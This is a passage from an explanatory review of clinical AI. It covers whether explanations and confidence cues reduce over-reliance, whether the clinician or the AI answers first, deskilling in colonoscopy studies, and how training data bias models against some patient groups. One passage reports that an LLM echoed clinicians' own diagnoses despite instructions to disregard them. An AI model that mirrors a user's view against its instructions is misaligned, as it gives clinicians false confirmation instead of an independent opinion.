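If a tool shows how it reached its answer, a clinician ought to be able to spot bad reasoning. For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the model. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested heatmaps with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226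 of them received predictions with heatmaps and 231 received predictions alone.

For three of the nine cases, the researchers deliberately biased the model that made the prediction. One of these models rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. So an attentive clinician had a chance to notice the fault.

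Clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right unaided. Predictions from the ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. Predictions from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which could be due to chance. Nearly 67% of the participants had not known that a model could be systematically biased. Heatmaps also show only which parts of an image a model relied on, not how it used them, so a bright patch over one lung is compatible with both a right and a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia.

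In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) also found no benefit from explaining the suggestions. Their 92 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions, 8 out of 30 of which were wrong. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Heatmaps made no significant difference, although the radiologists opened them in 83% of the cases that had one. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so the experiment provides little evidence about the quality of machine-generated ones. A chart of the factors behind each suggestion also made no significant difference, but the radiologists looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so its effect was barely tested.

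Most of the benefit may come from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant.

A scoping review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, warns that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, also a scoping review, cites a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, measured by both accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Some favourable studies don't show whether explanations reduce over-reliance,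 because they never tested wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, all the diagnostic advice was correct, so anything that increased trust would have raised accuracy.

### Confidence cues and past accuracy

A tool can indicate how likely each answer is to be right instead of explaining its reasoning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors who had received AI training. The doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. The design partly resembled that of the earlier trial in which flawed ChatGPT-4o advice misled trained doctors, but one group also received two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on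 benchmark tests. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured traffic light, which was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

In a randomised trial, doctors given the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only ChatGPT's recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, but the overall score doesn't show whether the doctors got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Half the recommendations were wrong, so doctors might also have scored higher just by trusting ChatGPT less. The trial also can't show which of the two cues helped.

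The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. Three other models could probably detect many of the planted errors, because nothing in particular would have led them to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar data may make it too, and the light could then be green despite the error.

In *Beyond Predictions*, an experiment outside medicine, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. They recruited 272 people online to judge whether strangers earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age and education. An AI model was correct for 80% of the 40 strangers they judged. One group worked without the model, and another saw only its prediction. The other three groups saw the prediction and one more piece of information: the model's overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence in that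 prediction, or its accuracy on similar people.

To calculate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict the first model's errors. The tree grouped people by characteristics linked to those errors. The screen showed the share of people in the person's group for whom the first model had been correct.

Participants without the model were right 78.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only its prediction and 79.6% for those who also saw the general accuracy statement. Participants shown confidence scores were right 82.5% of the time, and those shown accuracy on similar people were right 81.5% of the time. Both results were significantly better than having no model. But the researchers recruited the group without a model separately, so comparisons with that group were not properly randomised.

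The researchers also chose the model's eight errors so that the confidence score and the accuracy on similar people were both suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. The table shows the odds that participants followed the model, relative to those who saw only its prediction. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Added information | Model right | Model wrong, cue low | Model wrong, cue high |
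|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.3 | 1.4 (could be chance) | 1.3 (could be chance) |
| Confidence in this prediction | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Stating the model's overall accuracy seems to have raised trust about equally whether the model was right or wrong. The other two cues helped participants tell right predictions from wrong ones, since they followed more right predictions and, in total, no more wrong ones. But when a cue was misleading, participants were more likely to follow a wrong prediction than with no cue. A cue's value therefore depends on how often it gives a warning when the tool is wrong, which the researchers fixed at half of the wrong predictions in this experiment.

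*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later paper from the same group, applies these results to clinical software. It recommends showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases and calls this especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The original figures don't support that claim, because showing this accuracy nearly doubled the odds that participants followed confident errors. It did less harm than showing the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were also not clinicians, who might have checked a confident prediction against their own knowledge.

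Results from other experiments are mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, but showing them its past performance led them to follow it even when it was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved far more reasoning problems with an AI prediction than without one, but adding probabilities, heatmaps or explanations gave no detectable further gain.

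### Should the clinician or the AI answer first?

Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's answer should protect them from its errors. But it may also make them harder to persuade when the AI is right, as with the radiologists who rarely changed their diagnosis of prostate cancer.

Chen and colleagues brought those radiologists back at least 30 days later. This time, the radiologists first saw a summary of their own accuracy and the model's, and then read scans with the model's prediction on the screen, instead of answering before they saw it. They agreed with the model on 78% of scans, up from 76%. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, their accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% when they had answered first, and the model alone scored 70.0%. Neither the new order nor the feedback seems to have improved discrimination, although the radiologists worked faster,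 taking a median of 116 seconds per scan instead of 145.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% overall and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment. But the trial didn't plant errors in the AI's answers, and GPT-4 alone did better than the unaided clinicians. Following GPT-4 more often would therefore probably have raised clinicians' scores in either order, so the trial can't show which order protects better against wrong advice.

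Having clinicians answer first did let the researchers see what the AI changed. After clinicians read the AI's answer, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The AI raised scores about four times as often as it lowered them, and most changes were one or two points out of four.

Clinicians who answered first also got a less independent second opinion, because they pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first and 3% when the AI had, even though the model was instructed to disregard the clinician's answers. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. Software could avoid the problem by producing its own diagnoses before it receives the clinician's.

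### Withholding advice or deferring to a clinician

A tool can also abstain, giving no advice on cases it is likely to get wrong. The break-even error rate calculated earlier also applies to a single case. With the same assumed figures, the tool should abstain when its chance of being wrong is above about 19%, or above about 5% if an added error is five times as bad as a prevented one.

The threshold should be higher for cases that clinicians also find hard, because they have more to gain and less to lose from advice there. The screen also has to distinguish "no advice" from "nothing found", or clinicians may take a lack of advice as reassurance and miss an illness.

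Deferral goes further, because the software decides some cases by itself and sends the rest to a clinician. Agarwal and Salz conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to weigh AI predictions properly, it is best to give most cases to either the AI alone or a person alone, and few to a person with AI help. Over-reliance and under-reliance both disappear if nobody has to combine two opinions. The drawback is that no clinician checks the cases the AI decides.

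*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes one way to choose those cases. After an LLM has diagnosed each patient, the system gives the diagnosis a reliability score. The score can be based on an assessment of whether there is enough evidence for the diagnosis, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or the consistency of its answers over five runs. The system then ranks the cases, accepts those above a preset cutoff and sends the rest for review. The main test used 551 acute-care cases.

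The study measured the share of accepted diagnoses that were correct and the share of cases that clinicians no longer had to review. Raising the cutoff for accepting a diagnosis should make the accepted diagnoses more accurate, but it leaves clinicians with more cases to review. For example, if a system accepted 600 of 1,000 diagnoses and 97% of them were correct, 18 patients would have a wrong diagnosis that no clinician had reviewed. The cases left for clinicians would also be harder on average, and a test on stored records can't assess how well clinicians would handle them.

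### Training

Goh and colleagues suggest that teaching doctors to write better prompts might improve their results, but they did not test this. Researchers have seldom compared trained clinicians with untrained ones. In both trials by Qazi and colleagues, all the doctors had received AI training, so the trials can't show how much the training helped. Flawed advice still lowered the doctors' scores considerably in the first trial, so the training did not fully protect them.

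The second experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test. Before rating the mammograms, radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, or watched no video. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors. However, a short video about AI in general is weak training, and it gave the radiologists no practice in recognising the mistakes of the tool they were using. The study also split its 92 radiologists into seven groups across two experiments, about 13 per group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

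## Do clinicians lose skill when they work with AI?

Most experiments on over-reliance last a few hours, so they can't show whether months of work with a tool change what a clinician can do without it. The worry about lost skill combines three claims, any of which would mean worse performance on days without the tool. Experts may get worse at a task they no longer practise (deskilling), trainees who always have help may never learn it, and clinicians who keep their skill may try less hard when the tool is off. The remedies differ. An expert who has lost skill needs retraining, a trainee needs cases to work through alone, and someone who is only making less effort could recover at once.

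Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a US survey in which 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. In interviews for *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* (2026), everyone responsible for delivering AI mentioned over-reliance and deskilling, and no interviewee discussed whether AI might improve clinicians' skills. The survey and interviews recorded concerns but did not measure skill loss. The main studies that measured clinicians' unaided performance come from colonoscopy.

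### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. Detection software, which marks suspected growths on the screen, has raised the rate in many randomised trials.

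*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI software before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. The comparison covered roughly three months before the software arrived and three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival.

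| | Before the software | After, software off | After, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Across the 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. A comment in the same journal, quoted by Scimex, called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

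The fall may have been mostly in less dangerous growths. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy in both periods. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out a meaningful change.

Budzyń and colleagues also point out that if doctors do worse without the software once they are used to it, a trial that compares their aided and unaided work will exaggerate the benefit. In Poland the software seemed to add 2.9 points compared with unaided work in the same months, but detection with it was still 3.1 points below the original rate.

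### What else could explain the fall?

Those figures may mean that the doctors got worse and the software made up for about half of the loss. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection with and without the software.

There is good reason to suspect that the mix of patients changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. Their diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma. A larger share of the later patients were men, which should have raised detection. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age only into under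 60 and 60 or over. They also did not know why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones had come for a colonoscopy.

Workload may have changed too. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), suggests that the near-doubling of colonoscopies left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but the figures count only diagnostic colonoscopies. If these replaced screening ones, the doctors' total workload rose by much less. The study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths, so it can't show whether they hurried.

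The choice of patients for AI is less of a concern, because it depended on the date, so doctors could not save the software for difficult cases. Season is harder to dismiss, since the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. The study did not follow similar centres without the software over the same months to see how much their detection changed, which is the usual way to deal with all these problems.

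Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves think doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the software. They cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, which seems more like reduced effort than lost ability.

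In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a less worrying explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may put more attention into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They treat the Polish result as evidence that this is already happening, but the study did not measure where the doctors' attention went. In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

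### Studies that found no loss

The best contrary evidence is from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, and then after it was removed. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

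| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. This is reassuring, but less so for the experienced doctors. The confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. They also did no better while they had the software. If they mostly ignored it, it would have had little chance to affect their skill.

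The inexperienced doctors clearly used the software's help, so their results are more informative. However, they had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the software was removed.

Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that any loss may be temporary. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A quick recovery would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

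A Japanese study is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had the software in half of its endoscopy rooms. Doctors there worked both with and without it for three years, much as in Poland, but their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates even improved.

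This study also had no group of doctors who never used the software, so improvement from three years of practice might have concealed some harm. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 examined without it, yet the unaided group had 31 invasive cancers and the aided group had 16. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), they argue that the cancers were too large for the software to have made much difference, and that the two groups probably differed in unmeasured ways. That is plausible, but unmeasured differences between patients could also have affected the trend over time.

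None of these three studies randomised doctors to use the software or not. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish finding as a "signal", its term for a result from a single study or a design open to confounding, and the later results give no reason to upgrade it. A temporary drop in effort seems at least as likely an explanation as a lasting loss of skill.

### Do trainees fail to learn?

Rachael Bedard, a doctor who uses AI all the time, describes the worry about trainees in a 2026 Straits Times article, *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse*. She is confident that she has mastered the job and uses AI to help with a growing body of facts, but her students haven't mastered it yet.

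Trainees normally learn by taking on increasingly difficult cases under supervision, and a tool that keeps supplying the answer could take away that practice. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) call this problem "upskilling inhibition" in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*. Their review lists physical examination, diagnosis, clinical judgement and communication with patients among the skills at risk.

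The evidence behind this list is thin. Of the 22 papers in the systematic part of the review, six reported interviews about people's attitudes and the other 16 were reviews, essays or opinion pieces. Some of the papers treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling, and others treat it as a result. Natali and colleagues conclude that researchers lack systematic evidence on how, when and for whom AI causes loss of skill. They also note that AI could work as a teaching tool.

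In one study, doctors who had trained with detection software later found more lesions unaided than doctors who had trained without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors from each group on each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. Those who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%). The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught these doctors to inspect the bowel more carefully.

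The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates among trainees ranging from 14% to 36%, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points even if the software had no effect. Still, the study is one of the few to test trainees' unaided work after training. Randomised trials such as those pooled in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) measure trainees' performance while the software is on.

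Some of the clearest evidence of harm to learning comes from outside medicine. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task and half were prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because people need that skill to supervise AI. But the trial measured learning from one task on one occasion, whereas a trainee doctor does the same task hundreds of times with a senior colleague watching.

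Lenharo also describes accountants who had relied for more than ten years on automated software that did not use AI. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a better example of true deskilling than the Polish study, because the accountants had stopped doing the work altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided.

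### When does lost skill matter?

The most obvious danger is an outage. Catherine Menon, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre, gives cyber-attacks and failed computer systems as examples. The harm depends on how often the tool is unavailable. As with wrong advice, there is a break-even rate, here the share of patients examined without the tool at which losses cancel gains. It is again the gain with the tool divided by the sum of that gain and the loss without it, both measured from the original unaided detection rate.

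Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which software raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points. If doctors who use it lose the 6.0 points of unaided detection seen in Poland, the tool still does more good than harm unless it is off for more than 57% of patients. If the doctors in the 20 trials had already lost 6.0 points of unaided detection, the true gain is only 2.1 points and that threshold drops to 26%. A few days of outage a year would still fall well below it. But if the Polish figures reflect the software's real effect, it produced no gain to offset the loss.

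Short outages are therefore a fairly weak argument against a tool that helps. Cases the tool can't recognise are a stronger argument, because for those patients it is in effect always off. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors will look for the software's marks instead of for polyps, and so miss growths it doesn't mark. They stress the example of sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer. Budzyń and colleagues, who left these lesions out of their detection rate, agree that the loss could be greater for such lesions.

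Doctors also need skill to supervise the software. A doctor who can no longer read a scan unaided can't reliably tell when the software has misread it. Their review is then no longer a real safeguard, and nothing alerts staff to the problem as an outage would.

Losing a skill can be acceptable when patients no longer need it. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. His example is a recollection, not a study of outcomes, and it depended on surgeons becoming able to treat complications with the newer methods. Clinicians using detection software that misses certain lesions still need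 to be able to find those lesions themselves.

The usual proposal for preserving skills is regular practice with the AI switched off. Both letters recommend it, and so does *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation. However, the Polish doctors already had a great deal of such practice. If their decline was real, practice alone did not prevent it, and doctors may also need feedback on what they missed.

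### How could a trial settle the question?

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. If doctors who started with AI suffered a lasting loss of skill, it would carry over into their period without it. A safer design would randomly assign some doctors to get the software immediately and the others a year later. Any change in patients, season or workload would then affect both groups.

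All the doctors would take the same unaided tests before the trial, every three months during it, and after a period with the software removed. One test would use recorded colonoscopies with known growths, under conditions in which everyone tries their best. The researchers would also measure detection and inspection time in ordinary unaided colonoscopies. Doctors who had lost skill would do worse both on the recordings and in routine work, while doctors who were only making less effort would do worse only in routine work. A separate trial would randomise trainees at the start of their training and follow their unaided work after they qualify.

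Such a trial would have to be larger than the existing studies. It would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, if every result were independent. But results from the same doctor tend to be alike. With 40 colonoscopies per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.02 between the same doctor's results, each group would need about 1,450 colonoscopies and 36 doctors.

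## How do training data make a model wrong for some patients?

Doctors who stay alert and keep their skills can still get bad advice from a model that works less well for some groups of patients. They are unlikely to notice, because they see one patient at a time and the pattern appears only across hundreds of cases. The training data are usually the cause.

### When cost stands in for illness

Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average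 of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

The algorithm did not use race. Its makers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care over the following year, and care for sicker patients usually costs more. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and distrust of the health system.

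Unequal spending produces unequal scores. In a simplified example, groups A and B each have 100 patients and are equally ill, but the health system spends $3,000 per chronic condition on group A and $2,400 on group B.

| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Predicted cost, group A | Predicted cost, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | $9,000 | $7,200 |
| 4 | 30 | $12,000 | $9,600 |
| 5 | 10 | $15,000 | $12,000 |

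If a programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, it fills 50 places, 40 from group A and 10 from group B. Among patients with four conditions, it takes everyone in group A and no one in group B. Filling the same 50 places by number of conditions would give each group 25. The model can produce this gap without group membership as an input, because its inputs include last year's spending.

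Every cost prediction in this example is correct. The real algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Checking the algorithm's calibration against its own label would therefore have shown little error.

To show the size of the problem, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* attributes the increase to using illness instead of cost as the label, but the researchers tested the effect of the label separately. They trained three new models that differed only in their label, compared the top 3% of patients chosen by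 each, and found a smaller change.

| Label | Black share of those chosen | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of chosen patients who were Black. But the patients chosen this way accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

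The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84%. Doctors could also consider lower-scoring patients for the programme, but they had corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had used only the score.

Other labels and inputs can reflect how much care people get. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. All three are more likely to appear in the records of people who see doctors often, though none has much to do with stroke. Such a model may work poorly for people who rarely see a doctor.

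### Too few examples

Training usually minimises a model's total error, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose a set of 1,000 skin photographs has 950 of light skin and 50 of dark skin. A model that misclassifies 4% of the light-skin photographs and 30% of the dark-skin photographs makes 53 errors, and its overall accuracy is still about 95%.

In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues tested three skin-disease algorithms on 656 photographs with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. All three did worse on dark skin than on light skin. Further training on these photographs, which were more varied than the original training data, narrowed the gap.

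A shortage of examples can't explain every gap in accuracy between groups of patients. Images of women make up 48% of MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays from Boston, yet a model trained on it missed disease in women more often than in men.

### Errors already in the record

Some measurements are less accurate for some patients. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and it tends to read too high in people with dark skin. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken at about the same time. When the oximeter showed an acceptable 92% to 96%, the blood test showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. A model that uses oximeter readings will underestimate how ill some of these patients are. If its developers also used the readings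 to define the label, their tests of the model won't reveal the error.

Missed diagnoses in the training data cause the same problem. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors diagnose 90 in the first group and 70 in the second. A model that copied the doctors perfectly would match its training labels every time, but it would miss 10 ill people in the first group and 30 in the second.

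In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for such gaps in three public collections of chest X-rays and a combined set of 707,626 images. They trained models to label images "no finding", meaning no sign of disease, and measured how often the models gave this label to patients whose records showed disease. In MIMIC-CXR, one of the three collections, this error was more common for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often more common still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women.

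The same groups also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were wrongly classifying these patients as healthy, because a model that was generally less accurate for them would have made more errors of both kinds. But the same pattern could arise if disease is more common in some groups than in others. If fewer young people are ill, a model will tend to give young people lower scores. With one threshold for everyone, a larger share of ill young people then falls below it and a smaller share of healthy young people rises above it. In a reply in the same journal, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker argue that such differences in how common disease is, and in the quality of the labels, prevent firm conclusions about the models.

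The study's other results support some of that caution. The models' "healthy" classifications were more often correct for women and younger people than for men and older people. The main pattern reversed in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the models missed disease most often in men and people over 80. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying, and the test set contained very few people over 80. The labels are also a problem, because software extracted most of them from radiologists' reports and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for all groups.

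A later audit with better labels, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with their written reports instead of from disease labels. On 666 images carefully labelled by radiologists, the model detected three abnormalities about as well as, or better than, three other radiologists. But its rate of missed disease differed more between the sexes, age groups and races than theirs did. About 5% of the full collection's images came from Black patients. If the test set had the same proportion, it included about 36 such images, so the size of the racial gap is uncertain. On a much larger Spanish collection, the model's rate of missed findings differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

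### Shortcuts

A model learns whatever predicts the label in its training data, even if it is unrelated to the disease. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of images from one system and about 1% from the other, and a neural network could identify which system an image came from almost perfectly. Ranking the images by hospital system alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.86. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that models built to detect COVID-19 relied partly on text markers on the X-ray and the patient's position.

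A model can also use signs of treatment as a shortcut for detecting disease. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that a model for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.94 when the patients with the condition had a drain and 0.77 when they did not. The model therefore worked worse for untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

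Some models can also identify a patient's race from an image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally can't do this, and the researchers couldn't find out how the models did it. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

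Models may not be able to predict race from every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos but were much worse at predicting race. They seemed to predict race indirectly, using other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

A model's ability to recognise race becomes dangerous when its training labels are biased. If doctors have missed more disease in Black patients, the model may learn to give Black patients lower disease scores, even without race as an input. Yang and colleagues think this could explain the gaps they found, since CheXzero's internal data also contained information about race, age and sex. But this doesn't prove that the model used that information to diagnose disease.

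### Tests that change only the patient's identity

LLMs make this easier to test, because researchers can describe the same case twice and change only the patient's sex, race or income. For example, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) added one phrase at a time, such as "Uninsured", to descriptions of patients in an emergency department. If the model's answer changes, the phrase may have caused it.

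One of the largest tests of this kind is Young and Matthews's *EQUITRIAGE* (2026). They asked five LLMs to rate the urgency of 9,346 pairs of cases based on real emergency visits. Within each pair, only the patient's sex and first name differed. The models rated the two versions differently in between 9.9% and 43.8% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version. The ratio was 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash, and two models were close to even. Nemotron-3-Super, whose ratings differed most often, slightly favoured women.

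A high rate of changed answers can be misleading, because LLMs often give different answers to the same question. *Instability Floors* (2026) ran each of 16 fictional cases through a clinical LLM ten times without changing anything. The model's action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, and in 17.9% when the decision was whether to advise caution about controlled drugs.

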